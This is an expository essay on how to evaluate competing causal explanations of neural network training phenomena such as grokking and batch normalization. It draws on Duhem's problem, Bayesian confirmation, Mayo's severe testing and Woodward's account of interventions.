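# How to judge rival mechanistic explanations of neural network training

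## What a mechanistic explanation of training claims

A mechanistic explanation of neural network training is a claim that a particular process during training causes something researchers have observed. Machine learning has many such explanations, and many are disputed. Typically, one group proposes a process, and a second group then changes the network, the data or the training method. The second group finds that the observed effect persists without the process, or disappears even when the process is present, and concludes that the explanation is wrong. Whether that conclusion is right depends a good deal on exactly what the first group claimed, and papers are often vague about this.

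### Training in outline

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers inside it, its weights. Training is the search for good values of those numbers. Researchers start from random weights (the initialization), feed in examples whose answers they know, and compute the loss, a single number that grows with the network's errors. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up, so moving every weight a little way in the opposite direction brings the loss down. In symbols,

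θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ),

where θ is the full list of weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient, and η the learning rate, which scales the step.

Full-batch training computes each step from all the examples. That is slow on a large dataset, so most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch and so introduces some sampling noise. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into new weights. SGD is one optimizer; AdamW, a common alternative, also adapts the step size for each weight separately. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This holds down the weight norm, which measures their overall size as the square root of the sum of their squares.

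A network can reach a low loss just by memorizing its training examples. Researchers therefore measure generalization, the ability to handle inputs that played no part in training, by the network's accuracy on a separate test set.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that a researcher can write down every equation of a training run and record every weight and gradient in it. Training is hard to understand because it is complex. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, add that the full arithmetic of a run accounts for everything that happens in it but is still a poor explanation, because nobody can draw a general principle from it. A useful explanation has to identify the part of the arithmetic that matters.

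### Phenomena and mechanistic claims

A phenomenon of training is a repeatable fact about it that calls for an explanation. One much-studied example is grokking, or delayed generalization, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 on small arithmetic tasks. In a typical task, modular addition, the network must add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 113. It soon answers all its training examples correctly while doing no better than chance on the test examples. After thousands more training steps with little visible change, test accuracy jumps, often to nearly 100 percent.

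A mechanistic claim is a statement that a named process inside training causes a phenomenon, for example "weight decay causes grokking." *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) develops this claim in detail. In this account, a network can fit the training examples by memorizing them or by computing the general rule, and it memorizes first because memorizing is quicker to learn. But the general rule gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so continued training gradually moves the network from memorizing to the rule.

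*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rival explanation, in which the network first fits the data while hardly changing the internal features it had at initialization (researchers call this "lazy" training) and generalizes only when it later begins to change them. Rival explanations of one phenomenon may exclude each other, or both may be partly true. Kumar and colleagues themselves suggest that weight decay could help push a network out of the lazy phase.

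### Four readings of "M causes P"

The claim that a process M causes a phenomenon P can mean at least four things, and different experiments count against each.

| Reading | What it asserts | What would contradict it | What would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | P never occurs without M, anywhere | One sound case of P without M | M present and P absent |
| Sufficiency | Where M is present, P follows | M present and P absent | P without M |
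| Local cause | In a stated setting, M is what produces P | In that setting, P carries on unchanged without M, and no other process has stepped in | P without M in some other setting |
| Dose | M sets how strong or how fast P is | P keeps the same strength and timing when M alone varies | P at some strength or speed when M is zero |

Each of these claims also needs a scope, the range of settings it covers. The claim that a process is necessary anywhere has the widest possible scope. Limiting it to small transformers learning modular addition makes it more modest, and results from other kinds of network can no longer refute it. A sufficiency claim also needs to list the conditions that must occur together, because hardly any process is sufficient alone. Varma and colleagues list three that are jointly sufficient for grokking: the network has both a general solution and a memorized one, the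 general one is more efficient, and the general one is learned more slowly. They tested this list in a deliberately artificial simulation that used fixed lookup tables in place of learned solutions. Grokking appeared when all three conditions were present and disappeared when they removed either the efficiency advantage or the difference in learning speed.

The claim that a process is a local cause is easy to confuse with a narrow claim that the process is necessary. Suppose a house runs on grid power and has a generator that starts when the grid fails. If the grid connection is cut, the lights stay on, even though the grid was powering them before. Training may also contain substitute causes that produce the phenomenon once the original process is removed.

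### One counterexample, four verdicts

The claim "weight decay causes grokking" can be tested against a result from Kumar and colleagues. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on modular addition, using plain gradient descent without weight decay, and it grokked. Its weight norm rose during training, so the weights were not shrinking for some other reason either.

The reading that weight decay is necessary for grokking is false. One sound counterexample is enough to refute it, and this is not the only one. Varma and colleagues cite earlier observations, and Gning and Dohmatob (2026) have since proved, in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, that grokking occurs with zero weight decay in a model simple enough to solve on paper.

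A network trained without weight decay cannot show whether weight decay is sufficient for grokking, so testing that claim requires networks trained with it. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep over weight decay with ten runs at each level. None of the runs at 0.001, 0.01 or 5.0 grokked. All thirty of those runs used weight decay, so its presence alone is not sufficient.

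The local reading has not been refuted either. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer (the architecture behind language models) trained on addition modulo 113, and found that the weights shrank sharply just as test loss fell. Results from a different network with a different optimizer cannot show that weight decay had no effect in theirs. Kumar and colleagues also studied this kind of transformer, and eliminated the delay by rescaling the network's output. That is good evidence that something besides weight decay matters there, but it leaves open how much weight decay contributes.

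As for dose, the same ten-run sweep gave a mean of 12,700 steps to grokking at a weight decay of 0.1 and 2,100 at 1.0. A network that groks with no weight decay adds another point to this curve. It conflicts only with a very strict version of the claim, in which the delay is inversely proportional to weight decay all the way down to zero. The delay at zero would then be infinite, so a network that groks there would need a second process.

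These verdicts assume that we can reliably tell whether a setting allows grokking. A single successful run shows that it does, but a single failed run is weak evidence that it doesn't. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) repeatedly trained a tiny language model with 11,856 weights. Changing only the number of processor threads, which alters the order of additions and hence the rounding, flipped the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs. Success rates over many runs are better evidence of a setting's effect, and Ootani reports 20 percent without weight decay, 90 percent at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. Ootani counted any run that reached 70 percent test accuracy as a success, with or without a long delay, which is a looser standard than most. The rates fit the view that grokking depends on the amount of weight decay, though more is not always better.

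### How both sides come to win

Authors seldom say which reading they intend. Nanda and colleagues write that they have evidence that weight decay "is necessary for grokking", without stating the claim's scope. In the same sentence, they report that less weight decay makes grokking slower, and that their own networks do not grok on modular arithmetic without weight decay "or some other form of regularization" (another method of reducing overfitting). The first result concerns the amount of weight decay, and the second covers only one task and allows for other regularizers to replace weight decay.

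The critics' wording also varies in strength. Kumar and colleagues title one section "Weight Norm and Weight Decay cannot Explain Grokking", but in the text beneath it they write that theories of weight decay cannot explain grokking in general. In the conclusion they write that weight decay is not always necessary, and in the discussion of limitations that it is neither necessary nor sufficient but may amplify the effect. Their experiment fully supports "not always necessary", but the heading makes a much stronger claim.

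Varma and colleagues, publishing a month earlier, had already called the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, which they considered incomplete rather than incorrect. They suggested that gradient descent may also favor the general rule on its own, and that the speed of the transition may depend on the sum of the two effects. They were confident only that their account is at least part of the truth when weight decay is present. This narrower claim does not make weight decay necessary for the transition. It says that weight decay contributes where it is present, and that the effect depends on its strength. Kumar and colleagues can therefore correctly report counterexamples to weight-decay theories without refuting this one.

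This retreat weakens the theory, because the second tendency is a conjecture, and an auxiliary assumption that nobody has specified precisely could absorb almost any counterexample. This is a general problem with auxiliary assumptions. In its favor, the theory made two risky predictions within its own domain, and both proved correct: a network that had already grokked would lose its test accuracy again if training continued on a small enough part of the data, and the strength of weight decay would not affect how much it lost.

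Careful researchers leave the scope of their causal claims open partly because of the order in which they work. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that deep learning research is mostly exploratory. Researchers start from an experiment that works and look for regularities, instead of deriving a prediction and testing it. They then explain the result after seeing it, and several explanations often fit. A researcher who has studied only one setting doesn't know whether the explanation holds in others, and so can't state its scope with confidence. Writing "causes" leaves that scope unspecified, and probably also makes the abstract more appealing.

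### Narrow explanations and broad theories

Jeffares and van der Schaar doubt that much of this explanatory work is worth the effort. They focus on edge cases, their term for phenomena that surprise researchers but rarely turn up in practical systems. Examples are grokking, which appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network grows. They distinguish narrow ad hoc hypotheses, made to fit one such phenomenon, from broad explanatory theories of matters such as optimization or model size, and argue that edge cases are useful for testing the broad theories. Double descent mattered because it conflicted with the textbook rule that a model past a certain complexity only gets worse.

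To show how easy it is to produce a narrow explanation, they made up a silly one. They rounded every weight to a whole number and counted the primes, and the count, averaged over ten runs, tracked test performance in both grokking and double descent. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a network with small weights contains few primes, and in the grokking example the weights grow later in training, as test accuracy improves. Weight size is therefore a confounder, a third factor that moves with both the prime count and test performance. The spoof also shows that a matching curve proves little under any of the four readings, since nobody has intervened on the primes.

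They recommend that researchers preregister their work, recording a hypothesis and a test before running it, and do more to reconcile explanations that now appear in separate papers. They also give authors a checklist covering the architectures and optimizers with which a phenomenon has appeared, what the explanation predicts beyond its original setup, and where it agrees and disagrees with earlier work. They answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which theories will prove useful by arguing that a noisy guess is still better than a random one.

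Their argument is about value, and they grant that two equally accurate explanations can differ in usefulness, so it cannot settle whether a narrow claim is true. It also treats two faults, being narrow and being ad hoc, as one. If a claim is limited to small transformers before anyone tests it, it is narrow, but an experiment can still refute it. The claim is ad hoc if it is restricted to small transformers only after a counterexample appears. Preregistration helps with the second fault if the record states the claim's scope.

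Simon and colleagues are more hopeful about broad theory. They argue that a predictive science of training, which they call learning mechanics, is already taking shape, partly from idealized settings that researchers can solve exactly. One of their examples is a mechanistic claim that includes a number anyone can check. Under full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η, the sharpness of the loss, meaning its largest curvature in any direction, tends to climb to about 2/η and then hover there. The number comes from the simple case where the loss is a parabola with curvature s, and each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηs. Once s exceeds 2/η, that factor is larger than 1 in size, so every step overshoots by more than the last. In a real network, the growing oscillation pushes the weights toward flatter regions, which lowers the sharpness again.

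Proponents of learning mechanics acknowledge that networks simplified until they are linear in their weights do not learn new features, and that no theory yet reliably predicts how fast the loss of a realistic network falls as its size and data grow. They also expect learning mechanics to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, and accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. Jeffares and van der Schaar would use such cases as stress tests. They would count a failure on modular addition against a broad theory, while proponents of learning mechanics would treat it as outside the theory's scope, which is fair only if that scope was set before the experiment.

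Solvable models make it easier to see what a claim covers because the conditions are part of the mathematics. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) treats linear models trained with full-batch gradient descent, momentum and weight decay. In these models, some changes to the weights alter predictions on new inputs but leave every training prediction unchanged. The training error has no gradient in those directions, so weight decay alone moves the weights along them and sets the pace of generalization. Gning and Dohmatob mainly analyze a model with more training examples than noise features, where no such directions exist. The slow part there is learning from one informative but weak feature, which takes longer the weaker the feature is, with or without weight decay. Too much weight decay does harm. In one of their experiments, a level of 0.001 kept test accuracy from reaching the 95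 percent target, but with a feature ten times stronger the network reached it at every level they show.

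## Which assumption to blame when a prediction fails

Even when a mechanistic claim's meaning and scope are stated in advance to make it easier to test, it yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions. For example, a researcher might claim that weight decay causes grokking in a particular small transformer. To predict that the network will stop grokking when weight decay is zero, the researcher also has to assume that nothing else in the training shrinks the weights and that no other process will cause grokking instead. If the network still groks, the claim or either assumption could be wrong. Philosophers call this Duhem's problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem, who described it in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* in 1906.

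### Duhem's argument and Quine's thesis

Here h stands for the hypothesis under test, a for all the auxiliary assumptions together, and o for the predicted result. Duhem's argument has four steps.

1. Neither h nor a implies o alone, but h and a together do.
2. A researcher runs the experiment, and o does not occur.
3. Therefore "h and a" is false.
4. "h and a" is false if h is false, if a is false, or if both are. The failed prediction is consistent with all three cases, so logic alone cannot locate the error.

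The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts one of Duhem's examples. The theory that light consists of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the opposite. The physicist Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light is faster in air. Duhem denied that this refuted the particle hypothesis, because Newton's followers had derived their prediction from that hypothesis together with assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. He thought that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had wanted to. He concluded that no single experiment can settle a dispute between two theories by refuting one of them.

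The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine defended a much stronger thesis in 1951. Duhem had argued only that a failed prediction in physics does not identify the faulty assumption. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, including mathematics and logic, and held that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who is sure that there are brick houses on Elm Street, but sees none, could decide that they are on a different street or are hallucinating. Quine agreed that most such changes would be ridiculous, and thought that people avoid them because they prefer simple theories and small revisions.

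Duhem's argument follows from elementary logic, but Quine's thesis also assumes that a hypothesis can always be saved by changing other assumptions. Even if such changes exist, making them may be unreasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan argued that radical conclusions about science often come from confusing a weak version of this problem with a far stronger one. Disputes about neural networks require only the weak version. Researchers would not revise arithmetic to save a theory of grokking, but they commonly suspect a badly chosen learning rate, and they are often right.

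### Neptune, Vulcan and ad hoc rescue

Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be good science. In the early nineteenth century, Newton's mechanics gave the wrong orbit for Uranus. Astronomers kept the mechanics and questioned the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth planet would have to be to account for Uranus's observed orbit, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Gershman (2019) notes that resisting contrary evidence led to a discovery in this case, though psychologists tend to see such resistance as a flaw in reasoning.

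Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from what Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. But Vulcan did not exist. The error was in Newton's theory, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit. Before anyone looked for the two planets, astronomers could not have told from the logic of the proposals which one was right. Finding Neptune rescued Newton's theory but did not prove it, since the theory was false.

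Karl Popper wanted a rule to separate proposals like these from excuses. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), he allowed a new auxiliary assumption only if it makes the whole system more testable. An ad hoc assumption removes the conflict with the observed result but predicts nothing else. The proposals of Neptune and Vulcan both pass this test, because astronomers could look for each planet where it was predicted to be, although Vulcan turned out not to exist.

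In *The Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos applied the rule to a series of theories over time. Members of a research programme agree to protect a "hard core" of central claims and change only the auxiliary assumptions around it. A change is progressive if it predicts something new, and more fully so if observation later confirms some of those predictions. A programme is degenerating if its members only adjust auxiliary assumptions to catch up with other people's findings. By this standard, the Neptune and Vulcan hypotheses were both progressive because each predicted a new planet, but only the Neptune hypothesis was fully progressive, because astronomers then observed the planet.

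Both rules restrict the repairs a defender may make, but neither identifies the false assumption. Even the restriction is fairly loose, because Lakatos set no deadline for the new predictions to come true. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, also points out that Lakatos conceded that people can defend any hard core progressively. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) offers a Popperian way to do better, arguing that auxiliaries have their own records of passed tests, which researchers can use to decide what to give up.

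The rules do help with the weight-decay theory of grokking. The second tendency that Varma and colleagues conjectured is ad hoc until someone specifies its size. But if its effect adds to that of weight decay, as they suggested, a researcher could satisfy Popper's rule by measuring the delay before the network generalizes at several levels of weight decay, using those measurements to estimate the size of the second tendency, and predicting the delay with no weight decay before running that experiment.

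### Five auxiliaries in training experiments

Nearly every experiment that alters the conditions of training relies on five auxiliary assumptions.

1. The change removed the supposed cause and little else. Setting weight decay to zero removes one source of shrinkage, but the weights may still shrink for another reason. A change can also go too far and disrupt an unrelated part of training.
2. The researchers tuned the altered run as well as the original. A learning rate that suits one network may be poor for another, and an effect can vanish simply because the altered network trains badly.
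3. The measure tracks the quantity in the claim. If the claim is about how complex a network's solution is, a researcher who measures the weight norm is assuming that complexity and norm go together.
4. No substitute cause took over, as the generator does when the grid fails.
5. The new setting lies within the claim's scope.

Which of these assumptions matter depends on how the prediction failed. If an effect persists after its supposed cause is removed, a defender of the explanation can hardly blame poor tuning, since the altered run was tuned well enough to produce the effect. If the effect disappears while the supposed cause is still present, substitute causes are irrelevant, and poor tuning becomes a serious possibility.

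A stronger reading of the claim also leaves fewer ways to excuse a failed prediction. Someone who holds that weight decay is necessary for grokking in every network cannot blame the failure on a substitute cause or limited scope, because the claim rules out both.

### Calculating how much confidence to lose

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them as evidence comes in, have tried to work out how a failed prediction should affect each assumption. In the simplest version, a researcher learns only that h and a are not both true. Suppose that h and a are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is then P(h)P(a), and the probability that they are not both true is 1 − P(h)P(a). If they are not both true but h is, then a must be false, and the probability of that combination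 is P(h)(1 − P(a)). Dividing gives

P(h | not both) = P(h)(1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(h)P(a)).

The same formula with h and a exchanged gives the new probability of a.

Suppose a researcher starts out 70 percent confident in a mechanistic claim, so P(h) = 0.7. If the auxiliary assumptions are well supported, with P(a) = 0.95, a failed prediction lowers the probability of h to 0.035/0.335, or about 0.10, while the probability of a falls only to 0.85. If the auxiliaries are less well supported, with P(a) = 0.6, h falls to 0.28/0.58, or about 0.48, and a falls to 0.31. The same failed prediction therefore counts more strongly against the claim when the auxiliaries have better support from evidence other than the disputed experiment.

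That support is harder to get than it looks because a stands for all the auxiliaries together, so one weak auxiliary is enough to spoil an otherwise careful experiment. If the five assumptions above are independent and each is 90 percent likely, the probability that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, which is roughly the shaky case. For the whole set to reach 0.95, each assumption must be about 99 percent likely.

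### Dorling's moon and Strevens's objection

The calculation so far uses only the fact that the prediction failed. A researcher also knows what happened instead, and some explanations make that outcome more likely than others. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, used this information to explain an episode in astronomy. Laplace had calculated that Newton's theory accounted for a gradual speeding-up of the moon, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer fitted the same observations. Yet astronomers barely lost confidence in the theory. They gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and other influences on the earth's rotation were too small to matter.

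Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. Few serious rivals to Newton's theory would predict that the moon speeds up by about the observed amount, so he judged the observation 50 times as likely if the auxiliary was false as if the auxiliary was true and Newton was wrong. Mayo sets out the arithmetic, with ε for the smaller of these two probabilities. Newton's theory and the auxiliary together ruled out the observation, so if Newton was right, the observation's probability was 0 × 0.6 + 50ε × 0.4 = 20ε. If Newton was wrong, it was ε × 0.6 + 50ε × 0.4 = 20.6ε. These are nearly equal, so the observation hardly counted against Newton's theory, whose probability fell from 0.9 to 0.897. The auxiliary's probability fell from 0.6 to 0.003.

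The simple formula would have taken Newton's theory to 0.78 and the auxiliary to 0.13. The difference comes from how well the rivals explain the observation. In Dorling's version, with odds defined as the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false,

new odds of h = old odds of h / (1 + r × old odds of a),

where r compares two probabilities of the observed result. The top one assumes that h is false and a is true, and the bottom one assumes that a is false. For the moon, r was 1/50. When r is 1, the formula reduces to the simple one. The table shows the effect of r on the earlier examples, all with P(h) = 0.7 at the start.

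| P(a) at the start | r | h afterwards | a afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 1/50 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 0.6 | 1/50 | 0.69 | 0.01 |

When rivals explain the result badly, even a well-supported auxiliary can lose most of its credibility. Dorling considered this the main lesson, and thought it wrong to assume that the most probable hypothesis in a refuted group suffers least. He expected most social scientists to be in the opposite position from the astronomers, because they can usually find a plausible rival theory that predicts the result that counts against their own. Research on neural networks looks more like social science in this respect. The lazy-training account predicts grokking without weight decay, so r is far from 1/50 and the weight-decay explanation lacks the protection that Newton's theory had.

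In *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), Michael Strevens objected that Dorling's solution begs the question against people who think Duhem's problem has no solution. Dorling's result combines the effect of refuting "h and a" with any other effect the observation has on the probability of h. Strevens proposed isolating the effect of the refutation. This gives the simple formula when h and a are independent, and a version with P(a | h) in place of P(a) when they are not. On this approach, the assumption that was less probable before the observation is still less probable after it, so the two methods can give opposite verdicts. If the theory starts at 0.6, the auxiliary starts at 0.9, and r is 1/50, Dorling's method gives 0.56 for the theory and 0.067 for the auxiliary, while the simple formula gives 0.13 and 0.78.

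Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens relied on a much stronger idealization than it seemed, one that oversimplified the problem. Conditioning on the actual result gives the same answer as conditioning on "not both" only if the result is as probable when h is true and a is false as it is when h is false. In the moon case, those probabilities were 50ε and 20.6ε. Strevens answered that they had misread his central claim. He had meant to measure the part of the evidence's effect that comes from refuting the pair, and had not claimed that this was the whole effect.

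That answer justifies the formula but limits its use. Someone deciding how much to believe a mechanistic claim after an experiment needs the whole effect of the result, so they must also consider how well the rivals explain that result. The simple formula is a reasonable first estimate when the rivals explain the result about as well as a faulty auxiliary assumption would.

### Where the probabilities come from

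A more basic objection is that Bayesians can get almost any verdict by choosing suitable starting probabilities. Mayo calls Dorling's exercise a "homework problem" in which one takes the conclusion that scientists reached and finds degrees of belief that justify it. Exchanging the starting probabilities of the theory and the auxiliary, along with the assumptions about what each would lead one to expect, shifts the blame to the theory. Sober (2004) similarly argues in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem* that one person's subjective probabilities give nobody else a reason to distribute the blame in the same way.

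Sober shows, without using any starting probabilities, that a result can sometimes be strong evidence about the hypothesis h but weak evidence about the auxiliary assumption a. Suppose a patient tests positive for tuberculosis, and nobody knows which of two companies made the test. Here h is that the patient has tuberculosis, and a is that a particular company made the test. One company's test is positive for 997 in 1,000 people with the disease and 2 in 1,000 without it. The other company's test is positive for 990 in 1,000 with the disease and 5 in 1,000 without it. A positive result is therefore about 500 times as likely with the disease as without it on the first test, and about 200 times as likely on the second. But the result is almost no evidence about which company made the test.

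Researchers can sometimes test a mechanistic claim without settling an uncertain assumption. If they are unsure which learning rate is fair to an altered network, they can train it at every plausible rate. When the claim predicts the same outcome at all of those rates and the outcome never appears, the prediction has failed whichever rate is fair.

### Testing the auxiliaries separately

Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, proposes testing the auxiliary assumptions instead of assigning them probabilities. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart. Mayo accepts the comparison but points out that a doctor can test for strep throat without first listing every other illness that might cause the symptoms. Similarly, a researcher can check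 whether a learning rate was adequate without having any opinion about weight decay.

The test has to be severe. As Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, defines it, a hypothesis H has passed a severe test if two conditions hold:

- H agrees with the data.
- With high probability, H would not have passed the test so well if H were false.

The probability describes the testing procedure, not how strongly anyone believes the hypothesis. Suppose a treated group has more lung cancer than an untreated one, and a difference this large would appear by chance only 1 percent of the time if the treatment were harmless. The claim that the treatment raises the risk has then passed a severe test, because the procedure would very probably have shown a smaller difference if the claim were false.

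An excuse for a failed prediction must also pass a severe test. Mayo imagines a researcher who expects a treatment to cause cancer, finds no difference between the treated and untreated groups, and then searches the records until he finds that the treated group took more vitamins. The vitamins may have canceled the harm, but a long enough search will usually turn up some difference between two groups, whether or not it had any effect, so the vitamin explanation has not passed a severe test. Two training setups also differ in many ways. If someone defending an explanation checks 20 irrelevant differences, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of appearing to matter, the chance of finding at least one apparent excuse is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

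A better method is to give the suspected factor every chance to produce the unexpected result. Mayo argues that if it doesn't, the excuse fails. Suppose an effect vanishes in a new network, and a defender of the original explanation blames the critic's low learning rate. The critic can train the original network at the same low rate. If the effect still appears, a low learning rate is not enough to remove it, and the defender needs a more specific excuse, such as that low rates remove the effect only in the new network.

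Mayo also distinguishes between having evidence against an auxiliary and being unable to rule out an error in it. Dorling's figure of 0.003 implies that the moon's motion was strong evidence that tidal friction mattered, but on Mayo's account the observation only left that possibility open. Until astronomers tested tidal friction separately, they had no grounds to reject either Newton's theory or the auxiliary. The same is probably true of many disputed training experiments, where the result does not yet count against the claim being tested or the auxiliary.

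Some measurements from the solar eclipse of 1919 disagreed with Einstein's prediction of how far the sun's gravity would bend starlight. Arthur Eddington blamed distortion in a mirror, and he had separate evidence for this. He was a known supporter of Einstein, so opponents were suspicious. According to Mayo, what mattered in the debate was a detailed analysis of the data that implicated the mirror, and nobody offered Eddington's confidence in Einstein as evidence.

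Some auxiliary assumptions are easy to test severely. A wide sweep of learning rates would probably reveal a better setting if there were one. Researchers can check a measure on small networks where they already know the quantity it is supposed to track. Recording the weight norm throughout a run, as Kumar and colleagues did, would reveal whether the weights were shrinking without weight decay. A single run is seldom a severe test of any assumption when a change in rounding can flip the outcome, as in Ootani's experiments. Ruling out a substitute cause is harder, because nobody has a complete list of candidates. No experiment can show that a setting lies within a claim's scope, because the scope depends on what the researchers claimed.

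These tests only have to show that an auxiliary assumption is reliable, not that it is exactly true. Dethier (2019), in *How to do Things With Theory*, argues that auxiliaries are better understood as tools, which have to be reliable, and that Duhem was wrong to treat them as premises in an argument. For example, a learning rate slightly below the best one can still be good enough for the comparison.

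Many Bayesians reject severity as a measure of evidence because they accept the likelihood principle. This principle holds that once the data are in, all the evidence about the hypotheses within a statistical model lies in how probable each hypothesis makes those data. How the researcher searched and what the test might have shown instead are then irrelevant. Mayo replies that this lets weakly tested claims look well supported, particularly when researchers compare only two possibilities. For example, seeing one white swan refutes "all swans are black", but it is hardly a severe test of "90 percent of swans are white", because it does little to rule out 30 percent or 60 percent.

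That example also indicates that severe testing is most practical for auxiliary assumptions. To test a mechanistic claim severely, a researcher has to know what would probably happen if the claim were false, which is difficult because it could be false in ways nobody has thought of. An auxiliary assumption such as "the learning rate was high enough" can be false in only one way, and a researcher can check this by raising the rate.

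## Removing, adding or replacing the supposed cause

Researchers can test whether a process causes a phenomenon by removing the process and seeing whether the phenomenon goes away. But they can rarely change just one thing in a neural network. This difficulty complicates two long disputes, over why batch normalization speeds up training and over whether networks generalize well because of the sampling noise in SGD.

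### What makes an intervention clean

The philosopher James Woodward has worked out what an experimenter must do to X to learn whether X causes Y. He lists four conditions on the intervention, I, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*:

1. I alone sets the value of X, overriding whatever normally determines it.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X. Giving someone a drug fails this condition if they recover because they expect the pill to work.
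3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, apart from any on the path from X to Y.

The effect of X on Y is the difference in Y between setting X to one value and setting it to another, in the same background circumstances. The background matters because a change in X can have a large effect in some circumstances and none in others.

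Training experiments often break the second or fourth condition because the change alters other things too. For example, according to *Bug or Feature²* (2026), normalization layers that subtract the mean also stop weights from drifting steadily negative. Removing such a layer therefore affects both the normalization and the drift.

The other common problem is a substitute cause. If the researchers add the substitute themselves, they violate the fourth condition. But if removing X triggers the substitute, all four conditions can hold and the result can still mislead. In the earlier example of a house with a backup generator, cutting the grid connection is a clean intervention, but the experimenter would also have to keep the generator off to see what the grid had contributed.

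Geneticists have the same problem with knockouts, experiments in which they disable a gene. Sometimes the animal develops normally because related genes become more active. So geneticists don't assume a gene does nothing just because disabling it has no visible effect, and they may disable the related genes too.

### Batch normalization and the shift it was meant to reduce

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales the signals inside a network. For each unit, the layer takes the values x₁, …, xₘ that the unit produces for the m examples in the current batch, and computes their mean μ and variance σ². It then calculates

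x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) and yᵢ = γx̂ᵢ + β,

and passes on yᵢ in place of xᵢ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The network learns γ and β during training, so it can restore whatever scale and offset it needs. After training, fixed averages replace the batch's mean and variance, so the output for one image no longer depends on which others are in the batch. With this change, an image classifier reached its previous accuracy in 14 times fewer steps.

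Ioffe and Szegedy claimed that batch normalization speeds up training by reducing internal covariate shift, which they defined as a change in the distribution of activations (the values that units produce) "due to the change in network parameters during training". They argued that this shift slows training because each layer has to keep adapting as changes in earlier layers' weights alter its inputs. They mentioned other benefits of batch normalization, including higher learning rates, but put the shift in their title.

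### Putting the instability back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested this explanation by adding instability back after normalization. They trained three versions of a VGG network, a plain stack of image-processing layers, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The first had no normalization, the second had batch normalization, and the third had batch normalization with random noise after each normalization layer. To make the noise, they drew a new offset between −0.5 and 0.5 and a new scaling factor between 1 and 1.25 at every training step, then varied both slightly from example to example. These disturbances were substantial, since a normalized activation has a standard deviation of about 1.

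The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization. Both did much better than the unnormalized network, even though its activations were more stable than the noisy network's. As a control, Santurkar and colleagues added the same amount of noise to the unnormalized network, which then failed to train at all, showing that the noise was strong enough to do harm.

The control also suggests a way to defend part of the original idea. Noise that ruins an unnormalized network barely affects a normalized one, so normalization evidently makes networks more tolerant of shifting inputs, probably in part because the next normalization layer removes much of each disturbance. Perhaps batch normalization makes the shift harmless rather than smaller, but this differs from Ioffe and Szegedy's claim and needs its own test.

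The injected noise also doesn't fit their definition, because it came from a random number generator rather than from changes in the network's weights. Changes caused by learning can accumulate in one direction, leaving a later layer's weights out of date. Independent noise doesn't accumulate, so a later layer can learn weights that suit the average disturbance and keep them. The experiment is good evidence that, at least in this network, batch normalization does not work by holding the mean and variance of each layer's inputs steady from step to step, but it provides much less evidence about gradual drift.

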